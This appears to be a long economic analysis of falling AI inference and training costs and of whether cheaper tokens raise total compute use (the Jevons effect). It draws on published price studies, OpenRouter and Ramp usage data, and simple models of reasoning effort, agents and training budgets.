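| Roodman | Lowest cost per question at a set score | About 13 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark, adjusted for score | 5 to 10 times |
| Zhu | Token prices across the market, adjusted for capability | About 1.7 times (40%) |

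Zhu's rate is sensitive to how the index measures capability. Leaving out the six suspect benchmarks hardly changes the ranking of models, but it makes the measured decline much slower under two of the three statistical methods. Zhu also found no clear fall in the price per completed task. That result doesn't refute Roodman's, because Zhu had token counts from only one point in time and for few of the models that set Roodman's lowest prices.

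These differences matter for the Jevons argument. Suppose people use ten times as many AI tasks after a year, purely because the price fell. If it fell 13-fold, the elasticity of demand is about 0.9, and efficiency gains would reduce total compute. If it fell 40%, the elasticity is about 4.5, and the Jevons effect would be very strong. Estimates of how buyers respond must therefore use the price those buyers faced.

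### The rising cost of the best models

Gundlach and colleagues also tracked the cost of running the record-holding model on each benchmark. That cost rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year. The range is rough because each benchmark had only five to seven record-setting models in their data, but the upward trend is clear. In an extreme case, a high-effort version of OpenAI's o3 model cost about $3,000 per task on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

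The cost of achieving a given score can fall while the cost of the best available result rises. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the price of inference falls tenfold, but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference. Last year's best result then costs a tenth of what it did, but a customer who always wants the best model pays ten times as much.

Some of the recent progress in AI has come from spending more per answer. When Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant, scores on GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast as they did without that limit. On mathematics and software repair, higher spending made much less difference.

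Prices per token show a similar split. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that prices in the cheapest group of models halved every 1.1 years, while prices in the flagship group followed no clear trend. But Du defined flagship models as those costing more than $5 per million input tokens, so any model whose price dropped below $5 left the group, which would hide some of the decline. A better example of flagship prices not falling is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 at about 30 times the price of GPT-4o.

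The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the high cost will persist. Developers increasingly train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Ord thinks this mainly teaches models to make good use of longer outputs, so users must keep paying for more inference to benefit. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given capability falls fast and that data on reinforcement learning are limited. Both may be right, with costs staying high for the newest models while falling fast for each older level of performance.

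### Chips, algorithms and margins

The price of a task is p = mw/e, so it can fall because of a lower markup (m), a lower price per chip-hour (w) or higher efficiency (e). A 13-fold fall in price therefore doesn't mean that models have become 13 times as efficient.

Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, to separate the causes. Many companies compete to host these models, so their prices should stay close to cost. The researchers divided the fall in open-weight prices by the improvement in chips, which earlier research put at a 30% lower cost each year for the same performance, and credited the remainder to algorithms. Where prices for all models fell faster than those for open-weight models, the difference suggests that markups shrank. They estimated the following yearly factors, which multiply to the total.

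| Cause | GPQA Diamond | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Better algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Lower markups | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total fall in price | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The estimate for algorithms is about the same on both tests. The estimate for markups is much less certain, because the intervals for all models and for open-weight models overlap heavily.

Algorithms here include both model design and software. The main change in design is the mixture of experts, in which a model sends each token through only a few of its many parts. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Du describes this as an 18-fold saving in compute, which overstates the gain because a conventional model would need fewer parameters than V3 to match its answers. In software, engineers can store a model's numbers less precisely, or use a small model to draft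 several tokens that a large one checks at once. Such methods can save chip-hours even when they don't reduce the amount of arithmetic. Neither study measures design and software separately.

Du attributes −0.9% of the fall in cost to chips and about 103.7% to a residual, the part that the measured causes don't explain. Du takes this as proof that software and model design, not hardware, drove prices down. But Du's data are mostly prices, so the residual also includes the effects of price wars and lower margins. The split is also hard to check because Du doesn't show how it was calculated.

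Other evidence suggests that chips did contribute. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. Measured in logarithms, because the factors multiply, this growth would account for about 24% of a 5.3-fold annual fall in price, or 16% of a 13-fold fall. Du's figure may fit a shorter period, since Epoch AI found that performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. During a shortage, rental prices for chips can also rise even as new chips improve, so hardware can temporarily make AI more expensive.

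Profit margins have clearly affected prices too. Du dates a turning point in prices to May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o and DeepSeek started a price war with a model at $0.14 per million input tokens. The timing is plausible, but Du searched for the date with the strongest break, which makes the statistical test look more convincing than it is. In January 2025, DeepSeek offered its R1 reasoning model at $0.55, against $15 for OpenAI's o1. Du concludes that OpenAI's higher price reflected market power, since no firm could profitably charge $0.55 if reasoning were inherently expensive. This assumes, without establishing, that DeepSeek was making a profit and that the two models used similar amounts of compute.

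### Algorithmic progress in training

Training has also become more efficient. Epoch AI estimated some time ago that the compute needed to train a model to a given level halves about every eight months, which makes training 2.8 times as efficient each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay from February 2026, cites this estimate and a more recent guess of "maybe ~4x/year" by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. It also cites the threefold estimate by Gundlach and colleagues, but that figure is for the compute needed to run models, so its closeness to the training estimates may be a coincidence.

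Developers have spent more on training despite these gains. Epoch AI reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020 and that training costs have risen by a factor of 3.5 a year. As with inference, a given capability gets cheaper while the newest models get more expensive.

The best-known example of cheap training is DeepSeek's V3, the base model for R1. In a December 2024 technical report, DeepSeek said that training took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million, the source of the widely quoted $5.6 million. The figure covers only the final training of V3. DeepSeek noted that it leaves out earlier research and experiments on model design, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries, the purchase of the chips and the later training that turned V3 into R1. It is a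 fair estimate of the cost of repeating the training with a known method, but developing that method cost more.

Amodei argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek's V3 was roughly on trend. Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, nine to twelve months before DeepSeek trained V3. If efficiency improved fourfold each year, an equally good model would by then cost three to four times less to train. Amodei also judged V3 to be somewhat weaker, a difference he equated to about a factor of two in compute. Together, these two factors could explain a cost about eight times lower, or several million dollars. Epoch AI's slower rate of improvement would make the cost about six times lower, which is still roughly consistent with V3's. The factor of two is Amodei's own judgement, and he had reason to play down the achievement because he runs a competitor of DeepSeek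 and supports chip controls.

V3 looks much more exceptional when compared with the most expensive American models. Du compares its cost with an estimated $340 million for GPT-4.5, a 63-fold gap, and attributes the difference to DeepSeek's model design because American and Chinese developers pay similar prices per operation. But similar prices show only that OpenAI used far more operations, about 115 times as many by Du's figures. Much of that gap arose because OpenAI was trying to build a larger and more capable model, so it is weak evidence of DeepSeek's efficiency.

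## How much more buyers use when tokens get cheaper

Estimates of the price elasticity of demand for AI tokens run from 0.55 to 6.8. A 1% price cut raises use by about half a percent at the low end of that range and by nearly 7% at the high end. Most of the gap comes from differences in method. Researchers who compare the prices of similar products over short periods get figures close to 1, the level above which an efficiency gain raises total compute. Analysts who compare a whole market's token use and average price at two dates get higher figures, because they attribute all the growth between those dates to the lower price.

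Much of the evidence comes from one company, OpenRouter. It runs a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models through a single connection, and it publishes how many tokens each model handles. Its customers can switch models easily, so they may respond to prices more than a company with a long contract would.

### Different prices for the same model

The most careful estimate comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). Companies that host the same open-weight model often charge very different prices for it. The paper compares these hosts on OpenRouter, using 32,539 observations, each covering one model at one host on one day. It adjusts for how fast a host responds and how much text it accepts.

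Comparing hosts of the same model keeps differences in model quality from distorting the estimate. Better models cost more and also attract more users, so a comparison across models makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. When the economists ignored differences between models, they got an elasticity of 0.55, and when they allowed for them, it rose to 1.08. Their preferred version also allows for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity, and it gives 1.11. The standard error is 0.22, so the 95% interval is roughly 0.7 to 1.5, and the true figure could be on either side of 1.

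Even an exact figure of 1.11 would not establish a Jevons effect, because it includes customers who switch hosts. Suppose two hosts each serve 100 million tokens a day. One cuts its price by 10%, and its volume rises to 112 million. If 8 million of the extra tokens came from the other host, total use rose by only 4 million. If an efficiency gain let both hosts cut prices by 10%, neither would take customers from the other. Each would gain only the 4 million new tokens, so the market-wide elasticity would be about 0.4. Demirer and colleagues did not estimate the market-wide elasticity, but it must be lower than the figure for a single host. They concluded that their results count against a Jevons effect in the short run.

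Some of the measured response may come from OpenRouter's software rather than from buyers, because the software picks a host, partly by price, when a customer doesn't choose one. The estimate also leaves out closed models, which cost about the same at every host and process most of OpenRouter's tokens.

The long-run response could be larger, because nobody has time to design new products around a price difference that lasts a few days. The economists themselves note that firms may need time to decide how much to use language models.

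They also compared use before and after new models came out. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of the previous version fell almost as much as use of the new one grew. But when two cheap, fast models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, gained a lot of use, demand for the other leading models carried on much as before. That suggests low prices bring in work that people were not previously giving to AI. However, a simple before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a big new customer joining OpenRouter in the same week.

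### Groups of models

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a New York University thesis, also included closed models. Only about 0.02% of the price variation in the data came from models changing price over time, so Lisk sorted each company's models into flagship, balanced and value tiers and followed 20 of these groups for 27 weeks, from August 2025 to February 2026. The average elasticity was 0.78.

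A group's average price can fall because customers move to a cheaper model within it, even if no model changes price. To avoid this problem, Lisk used only the price differences predictable from the number and quality of competing models. The method works if companies don't time their releases to suit demand, but they may well time them that way.

The result also depends on the size of the potential market, which nobody can observe. Lisk assumed it was twice OpenRouter's actual volume. The elasticity is 1.10 if the potential market is 1.5 times actual volume and 1.21 if it is 2.5 times. At three times, the model fails, implying that higher prices increase use. The estimate is too sensitive to this assumption to show whether the elasticity is above or below 1, and Lisk calls the level suggestive. Like the estimate for hosts, this estimate includes customers who switch between products.

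### The summer 2026 discounts

A large, sudden price cut is easier to study than small daily differences. OpenAI halved the price of two new models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, on OpenRouter from 27 July to 14 August 2026. On 30 July it also cut its list prices by 20% for Terra and 80% for Luna, so OpenRouter customers then paid 60% less for Terra and 90% less for Luna than at launch. A third model, Sol, was released the same day as the other two and stayed at full price, so it shows roughly what happened without a discount.

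OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* gives the changes in daily token use. We calculate the spending and elasticity figures below from those changes, ignoring the first three days, when the discount was smaller.

| Model | Price | Daily tokens | Spending | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | −60% | ×5.6 | ×2.2 | 1.9 |
| Luna | −90% | ×13.8 | ×1.4 | 1.1 |
| Sol | Unchanged | ×1.1 | ×1.1 | – |

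Both elasticities are above 1, but they too include switching from other models. Terra and Luna together went from 0.7% of OpenRouter's tokens to 7.8%. About three quarters of that gain in share came from other companies' models and the rest from other OpenAI models. Use of the other companies' models still rose slightly over the same weeks, so the discounts may have captured growth that would otherwise have gone to competitors. We cannot tell how much of the extra use was new, because nobody knows how fast the competitors would have grown without the discounts.

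The comparison with Sol is also imperfect. All three models launched on 9 July, so the "before" period covers only their first two and a half weeks, when use of a new model may be rising anyway. Some customers may have switched from Sol to the discounted models, which would make the effect of the discount look larger.

When the extra 50% discount ended, the lower list prices stayed in place, but customers had to pay twice as much as the day before. Even so, average daily use of the two models over the next six days was 38% higher than during the discount. OpenRouter attributed the increase mostly to "a few whales", meaning very large customers. Only about a third of the more than 100,000 customers who had used the models during the discount were still using them.

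Large customers may have needed a few weeks to test the models and connect them to their own systems, so they responded to the low price only after it had ended. If so, studies that compare prices over days miss part of the effect. But six days of data from a handful of companies could also reflect decisions unrelated to price.

### OpenRouter's totals for 2026

OpenRouter also publishes figures for all the tokens its customers pay for. According to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026), paid use rose 44-fold between the week of 5 January and the week of 16 November, while spending rose 7.6-fold and the average price per token fell 83%. If the lower price caused all of the growth in use, the elasticity was about 2.2.

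OpenRouter's own elasticity measure fell during the year, from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth up to mid-November. In the latest four-week comparison, token use rose 39% and spending did not grow, which puts the elasticity close to 1. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, mistakenly took the figures to mean that the elasticity is falling "ever closer to zero". At an elasticity of zero, customers would have bought no extra tokens, and the lower average price would have cut spending by 28%.

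These ratios are not true elasticities, because demand would have grown even at constant prices. A 44-fold rise in use fits an elasticity of 2.2 if nothing else raised demand, or 0.8 if other causes raised demand 11-fold.

Earlier growth gives a rough idea of how large those other causes might be. In Lisk's data, weekly use tripled in the six months to February 2026, while the prices of individual models hardly changed. At that pace, use would have grown about sevenfold between January and November. If that growth had nothing to do with price, the elasticity for 2026 is about 1.05. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because some of the growth in those six months was a response to companies releasing better models at the same price.

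The ratio could have dropped from 5.5 to 1.2 without buyers becoming less sensitive to price. It is unreliable when prices barely change, and they seem to have barely changed in the spring. YipitData, a company that tracks business spending, found that the prices customers actually paid for tokens fell only 6% in the first five months of 2026. If use rises 40% for reasons unrelated to price while prices fall 6%, the ratio is 5.4. Once prices started falling quickly in the summer, the same growth in use would have produced a much lower ratio.

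### How the average price falls without a price cut

The average price per token also depends on which models customers use. Ramp (2026), which provides corporate cards and expense software, published the prices its customers actually paid in April 2026. A million tokens cost $1.00 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.07 on OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano.

Suppose a company sends 100 million tokens a month to Opus and pays $100. It then starts sorting incoming emails automatically with GPT-5-nano, which uses another 100 million tokens a month and adds $7 to the bill. The company's token use has doubled, its spending has risen 7%, and its average price per token has fallen 47%. Dividing the change in token use by the change in average price, as before, gives an elasticity of about 1.1, even though there was no price cut for the company to respond to.

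We can learn little from a ratio close to 1, because the average price is spending divided by tokens. Whenever token use grows and spending stays about the same, the ratio comes out near 1, whatever the cause. OpenRouter's ratio of 1.2 therefore shows little more than that spending rose slightly while token use rose a lot.

Cheap models handle most of OpenRouter's traffic. In *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?*, Selland (2026) found that over about six weeks from early August, roughly 80% of tokens went to models costing less than $1 per million input tokens, and 3.3% to models costing $5 or more. Six weeks is too short to show how much the mix changed over the year, but with shares like these, a few large new jobs on cheap models can greatly lower the average price.

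When software repeatedly sends a model the same instructions, the seller can reuse stored work from earlier requests and charge up to 90% less for those tokens. As repeated text makes up more of a customer's tokens, the average price per token also falls, even though list prices stay the same.

Small models and reused text also need less compute per token, so compute on OpenRouter probably grew much less than 44-fold. Spending is a better measure of compute growth, though shrinking margins and rising chip rents distorted it in 2026.

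OpenRouter's totals also leave out purchases made directly from AI companies. If a developer switches from buying directly from Anthropic to buying through OpenRouter, OpenRouter's totals rise even though worldwide use hasn't changed.

### What businesses on Ramp pay

Ramp's data cover spending by ordinary companies as well as software developers. Its adoption figures cover more than 85,000 American businesses, but the token figures come from a smaller group that uses a Ramp product to track its AI bills. Ramp says this group is not representative.

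Some widely quoted figures from this group are inconsistent. Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, reports that from January 2025 to November 2026 token use rose 85-fold and spending 29-fold, while the price fell to 46% of its former level. The use and spending figures imply that the price fell to 34%. Tunguz also reports an 11.1-fold rise in use, a 4.7-fold rise in spending and a 43% fall in price, but the rises in use and spending imply a 58% fall.

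The elasticity estimates depend heavily on the choice of price. Tunguz's estimate of 4.3 for Ramp uses the 43% figure, and using 58% instead lowers it to 2.8. The same correction lowers Tunguz's OpenRouter estimate, the highest in the published range, from 6.8 to about 4.5. Both corrected figures still count all growth as a response to price.

Ramp's monthly comparison has a smaller version of this problem. Between late September and late October 2026, token use rose 37.1% and spending rose 8.9%, which implies that the average price fell by 21%. But Ramp reports a 26.8% fall for OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Those two companies sold about 97% of the tokens, so the other sellers are too small to explain the gap. Ramp presumably doesn't calculate the price by dividing spending by tokens. The elasticity for the month is about 1.4 if the price fell by 21% and about 1.0 if it fell by 26.8%.

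A single month is also a poor basis for an estimate, because moving the starting point by three weeks can greatly change the measured price cut. Ramp's customers paid OpenAI about 48 cents per million tokens in early September, 80 cents in late September and 46 cents in late October. The late October price was about 43% below the late September price but only about 4% below the early September one.

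Ramp's prices fell partly because buyers chose cheaper models. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that the average price fell 41% between March and September, from $1.15 to 68 cents. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, attributed the fall to both price cuts and customers' choice of cheaper models. Frontier models' share of use fell from 53% in early August to 45% by September, and some companies were steering staff away from those models by default.

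The biggest spenders may be the first to cut back. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the top 1% of firms cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August, and that Kharazian told Axios in November that the heaviest users were slowing their spending fastest. But Ramp's figures show that median spending in the top 1% rose 12% from August to September, so it is too early to call this a lasting decline.

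Ramp's data also omit many large contracts. Tunguz notes that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces, which corporate card data don't include. Anthropic's total revenue grew 13.6-fold, to $16.3 billion, in the first half of 2026. Tunguz also notes that its quarterly sales growth rose from 48% to 132% after Claude Opus 4.5 lowered the cost per task in November 2025. He infers an elasticity well above 1. However, Opus 4.5 was also more capable than its predecessor, so customers might have bought much more of it even at the old price.

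Other broad comparisons have the same weakness. Analysts at the consultancy Bain found that the cost of tokens halved in the year to December 2025 while use grew by 450% (Rogelberg, 2026, *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*). That gives a ratio of 2.5. But the analysts attributed the growth partly to companies upgrading to better models, which they might have done without a price cut.

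*Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) points out that Google processes 330 times as many tokens as it did two years ago and argues that prices have fallen almost as fast, which would put the ratio just above 1. But Google's total includes many tokens from free products, such as its search engine, whose users never see a token price.

### The Silicon Data index

In June 2026, an index from the data company Silicon Data became popular evidence for the Jevons effect. In *Cheaper Tokens, Bigger Bills*, Slok (2026), chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, described the index as tracking total spending on language models and said it had roughly doubled since late 2025. He called this "Jevons paradox in action", and Fortune repeated the claim.

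Salas explains in *LLM Token Expenditure Index* that the index tracks the average price customers pay per million tokens, not their total spending. Each model is weighted by how much customers spend on it, so the index rises when companies move to more expensive models or when sellers raise prices. When the index doubled, the typical dollar was buying tokens that cost twice as much. Total spending probably rose too, but the index can't show that, let alone that cheaper tokens caused it.

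Because the index weights prices by spending, a fairly small move towards expensive models can raise it a lot. Suppose customers buy 90 million tokens at $1 per million and 10 million at $10 per million. The ordinary average is $1.90 per million, but the average weighted by spending is $5.74, because more than half of the money goes to the expensive model.

The index began to fall around June, and the trading firm Citadel Securities suggested that customers were moving to cheaper models. By August chip rents were rising again while the index kept falling, and Citadel Securities' *Elastic Expectations* (2026) took this as tentative evidence that cheaper AI was creating enough new use to support demand for compute. That is possible, but chip rents would also rise if demand were growing for other reasons or if developers needed more chips for training.

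### Fixed budgets or slow redesign

By autumn 2026, token use on both OpenRouter and Ramp was growing quickly while spending grew slowly or not at all. One explanation is that companies have started to limit their AI budgets. Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months and then, according to Bloomberg, capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month. Amazon and Meta scrapped leaderboards that ranked employees by token use.

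A company that always spends the same amount on tokens has an elasticity of exactly 1. Companies that already had enough AI and kept some of the savings would push the elasticity below 1.

The other explanation is that companies need time to build products around cheaper tokens. Use may have plenty of room to grow. In September the median firm on Ramp that paid for AI spent $15.70 per employee, while the median among the top 1% spent $9,568. Lower prices could eventually raise ordinary firms' use enormously if those firms spend so little because nobody has yet built the right products for them, but will change little if those firms have few tasks that suit AI.

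If budgets limit token use, it should level off soon after prices stop falling, whereas if companies are slowly redesigning their products, use and spending should keep growing for months. The growth in Terra and Luna use after the discount fits the second explanation, but that evidence is limited. Both explanations could also be true over different periods, since a company can keep to its budget this year and set a larger one next year.

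| Source | Comparison | Elasticity | What else the figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | Hosts of the same model, by day | 1.1 | Switching between hosts |
| Lisk | Groups of models, by week | 0.8 to 1.2 | Switching between products |
| OpenRouter, discounts | Two models before and during a price cut | 1.1 and 1.9 | Switching between products |
| Ramp | September to October 2026 | 1.0 to 1.4 | Other growth, changes in model mix |
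| EconoTimes, OpenRouter totals | January to November 2026 | 2.2 | Other growth, changes in model mix |
| Bain | December 2024 to December 2025 | 2.5 | Other growth |

Over days or weeks, the market-wide price elasticity of demand for tokens is probably below 1. The best estimate for a single host is only about 1.1, and that includes customers who switched from other hosts. A sudden efficiency gain would therefore probably reduce the compute used for inference at first.

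Nobody has separated the effect of price over a year or more from the other causes of growth in demand. Ratios of 2.2 and 2.5 would be right only if demand had not grown for any other reason, which is hard to believe when the models improved so much and so many companies started using them. A long-run elasticity somewhere around 1 fits the evidence best, but it could easily be a few tenths higher or lower. That uncertainty matters because a tenfold efficiency gain would cut total compute by more than a third at an elasticity of 0.8 but double it at 1.3.

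## Why savings go into longer reasoning, agents and larger models

When AI gets cheaper, buyers can use the savings to let a model reason for longer about each question or to give it jobs that take hundreds of steps, instead of just running more of the same tasks. Developers can use the savings to train larger models. These uses take more compute per task or per model, so if they become common enough, efficiency gains could raise total compute use in the long run even if they lower it at first.

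### Longer reasoning

A reasoning model gives better answers when it writes out more intermediate steps, up to a point. Many models have an effort setting that lets the customer choose how much the model writes. Dubach reports that when the testing company Artificial Analysis ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a set of benchmarks, the model wrote 218 million tokens at maximum effort and about a tenth as many at low effort. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* lists 260 million for maximum effort, perhaps for a different version of the tests. Either count is about three times the median model's.

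Each further increase in effort improves the results by less. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and The Decoder give figures for the earlier Opus 5 on AA-Briefcase, a test of multi-step office work. The test's ratings work like chess ratings, so a higher rating means a model's work wins more comparisons.

| Effort | Cost per task | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Low | – | 1223 |
| Medium | – | 1470 |
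| High | $10.41 | 1606 |
| Extra high | $14.26 | 1693 |
| Maximum | $17.79 | 1720 |

Raising the setting from high to extra high costs $3.85 more per task and adds 87 rating points. By the standard formula for such ratings, the higher setting would win about 62% of comparisons. Going from extra high to the maximum costs another $3.53 but adds only 27 points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 54%. A law firm might pay the extra $3.53 for work on a contract worth millions, but few people would pay it for a routine email.

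A price cut lets more customers afford the higher effort settings. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the model costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical workloads. If every price in the table fell by 40%, maximum effort would cost $10.67, about what high effort costs now. A customer with a fixed budget could then switch from high to maximum effort and spend the entire saving on longer reasoning. If the price fell because of an efficiency gain, that customer's compute use would hardly change.

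Other customers will keep the savings. Opus 5 at high effort scored slightly better on this test than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which cost $22.30 a task. A company satisfied with Fable 5 could therefore switch to Opus 5 and cut its bill by more than half without getting worse results on this test.

Longer reasoning matters most where the number of tasks is limited. Dubach imagines a bank that has approved $2 million for reviewing contracts with AI. If token prices then fall tenfold, the bank could review ten times as many contracts for the same money, but it may not have that many. It could still use up the budget by having the model check each contract more thoroughly.

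Wiesner and colleagues argue that demand for reasoning has no natural limit. Demand for video is limited by how much people can watch, and models trained on human writing improved more slowly once they had used most of the good text. Reasoning models can keep improving by generating and checking their own attempts. Even if hardware became ten times as efficient and software a thousand times, Wiesner and colleagues expect the gains to go into deeper reasoning and larger deployments. But buyers will stop adding reasoning when the next improvement is worth less to them than it costs. Cheaper compute leads them to buy more reasoning, but total compute use rises only if the extra reasoning takes more compute than the efficiency gains save.

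### Agents

An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly to carry out a task. It uses the model's output to take actions, such as searching the web or editing a file, and returns the results to the model. Token use can grow much faster than the number of steps because the model usually processes all the earlier text again at each step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes 55,000 tokens over ten steps and about 5 million over 100. Compute grows more slowly than the token count because providers can store and reuse the results of earlier computation.

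Newer models also tend to take more steps. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at maximum effort took about three times as many turns as Sonnet 4.6 on tests of professional work. On one of those tests, it took about six times as many turns at maximum effort as at low effort. It also scored higher than Sonnet 4.6 on Artificial Analysis's overall index and used about 40% more output tokens per task.

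Agents can increase token use quickly. Google's internal AI tools for developers processed half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 and more than 3 trillion a day by May, according to *I/O 2026*, an edited speech by Google's chief executive (Pichai, 2026). At the May rate, Google's programmers used more tokens in four days than all of Google's products had used in a month two years earlier. We can infer little from this growth about how demand responds to price, because the programmers had also just received a better model and a redesigned coding platform.

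### More customers or more tokens per task

Zhang and Zhang built a model of how cheap tokens could lead companies to adopt agents. A company's token use equals its output multiplied by the tokens it spends on each unit of output. The price elasticity of demand for tokens is therefore the sum of two parts:

ε = ε(output) + ε(tokens per unit of output)

Suppose a 1% cut in token prices leads a company to review 0.6% more contracts. Its total spending on tokens rises only if it also uses over 0.4% more tokens per contract. Zhang and Zhang expect a moderate increase in the number of tasks and a large increase in tokens per task, because cheap tokens encourage companies to redesign their software around agents.

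In their model, tokens per unit of output rise in a straight line with the complexity of the design. A simple prompt has complexity 0 and uses one token per unit, while an agent with complexity 5 uses about ten. At complexity 5, a 1% increase in complexity raises token use by 0.9%, but at complexity 0.5 it raises token use by only about 0.5%. A company with a very simple design must therefore increase its complexity by a much larger percentage to produce the same percentage increase in token use.

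Token use could rise abruptly as prices fall. Suppose a company can choose between a simple design and an agent that doubles the effective intelligence it gets from a model but uses ten times as many tokens per unit of output. In Zhang and Zhang's production function, that doubling raises output by 32% with the same staff. The agent is more profitable only if tokens for the simple design cost less than about 2.6% of the company's revenue. Once token prices fall below that point, the company switches and its token use jumps 13-fold. Further price cuts then have little effect until an even more complex design becomes worthwhile. Demand is very elastic if many companies are close to switching, but it may be inelastic before and after.

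The result depends heavily on how much a more complex design improves output. The condition in Zhang and Zhang's proof is only the usual elasticity threshold of 1. They assume that added complexity keeps improving output, though by less and less, and they don't report the values they used for that benefit. If extra steps stop helping once a contract review is correct, the second part of the elasticity could be close to zero.

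The paper's simulation, in which the price of tokens halves, gives an elasticity of 1.42. The simulated companies increase the depth of reasoning by 45%, memory by 38% and the use of tools by 25%. These results follow from the simulation's assumptions, not from measurements of real companies. The elasticity calculation is also unclear. If 1.42 is a simple ratio of percentage changes, as the paper's formula suggests, halving the price raises token use by 71% and lowers spending by about 15%. If the percentages are relative to the midpoint between the old and new values, as is usual for an arc elasticity, token use nearly triples and spending rises by 40%. Only the second reading fits the paper's conclusion that revenue rises.

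The simulation also holds the model's basic ability fixed. In practice, a cheaper model is often also more capable, and a more capable model may need fewer attempts to finish a task. Efficiency gains that come with better models could therefore reduce tokens per task in some uses and make longer tasks possible in others.

### Google's token counts

Google's products processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024, about 480 trillion in May 2025 and more than 3,200 trillion in May 2026, according to Pichai. The count rose 49-fold in the first year and nearly sevenfold in the second.

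We can roughly apply Zhang and Zhang's split to Gemini, Google's chatbot app. In the year to May 2026, its monthly users increased from 400 million to more than 900 million, and daily requests rose more than sevenfold. The average user therefore made about three times as many requests, so heavier use added more to the growth than new users did. Google didn't say how many tokens each request took, so we can't tell how much demand for compute rose because of longer reasoning.

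Only about a quarter of the tokens Google processed in May 2026 passed through the interfaces that developers use to build its models into their own software. Most of the rest came from Google's own products, including search, where 2.5 billion people a month see AI summaries. Falling costs probably made it affordable to add summaries to so many searches.

Google doesn't publish the mix of models behind its totals, so the rise in tokens can't be converted into growth in compute.

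### How much compute to spend on training

Compute saved on inference can go directly into training. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and uses 60,000 to serve customers and 40,000 for training. If inference becomes twice as efficient and customers ask for the same amount of work, this frees 30,000 chips. The developer can then train with 70,000 chips without buying any more. More efficient inference also helps reinforcement learning directly, because the model must generate many attempts during training and each attempt takes less compute.

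Training itself also becomes more efficient. Suppose a developer buys an amount of compute C at price w, and now let e stand for training efficiency. The product eC is effective compute, meaning that doubling either efficiency or the number of operations has the same effect on the model. If V is the commercial value of the resulting model, the developer chooses C to make this profit as large as possible:

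V(eC) − wC

The developer adds compute until one more unit increases the model's value by only w. Whether an efficiency gain leads the developer to use more compute depends on how that value grows.

Suppose value grows as a power of effective compute, V = B(eC)^a, where B sets the scale and a is between 0 and 1. Each further unit of compute adds less value, but the best choice of C still rises with efficiency:

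C ∝ e^(a/(1−a))

If value instead grows as a logarithm, V = B ln(eC), an efficiency gain doesn't change how much compute the developer buys. Because ln(eC) = ln(e) + ln(C), the gain adds the same amount to the model's value at every level of compute. The value of an additional unit of compute is unchanged, so C stays at B/w.

Value could also stop growing. If a model with effective compute T can do everything that customers will pay for, the developer buys only T/e. The table below gives the effect of a tenfold efficiency gain in each case.

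| How value grows | Compute the developer buys |
|---|---|
| As a power, a = 0.5 | 10 times as much |
| As a power, a = 0.2 | 1.8 times as much |
| As a logarithm | Unchanged |
| Not at all beyond T | A tenth as much |

Value is more likely to level off gradually than to stop at a fixed point. One formula for this is V = B(1 − exp(−eC/k)), where k sets how soon the levelling off begins. The best choice is then

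C = (k/e) ln(Be/(kw))

as long as Be/(kw) is above 1. If that quantity starts at 1.1, a tenfold efficiency gain raises training compute 2.5-fold. If it starts at 10, the same gain cuts compute by 80%. The same market can therefore show a Jevons effect while models are weak and lose it once they are good enough, much as Bessen found for cloth.

In every case, a developer uses more compute as efficiency improves if 1% more effective compute lowers the value of the next unit by less than 1%. This is the same as the earlier threshold, where the developer's demand for effective compute has a price elasticity above 1.

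Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs, predict that a model's errors will decline as developers add compute and data, but each further improvement takes much more of both. An efficiency gain therefore lets a developer with a lot of compute build a better model than before, which is called the performance effect. Researchers know less about how much customers will pay for the better model, which scaling laws don't predict.

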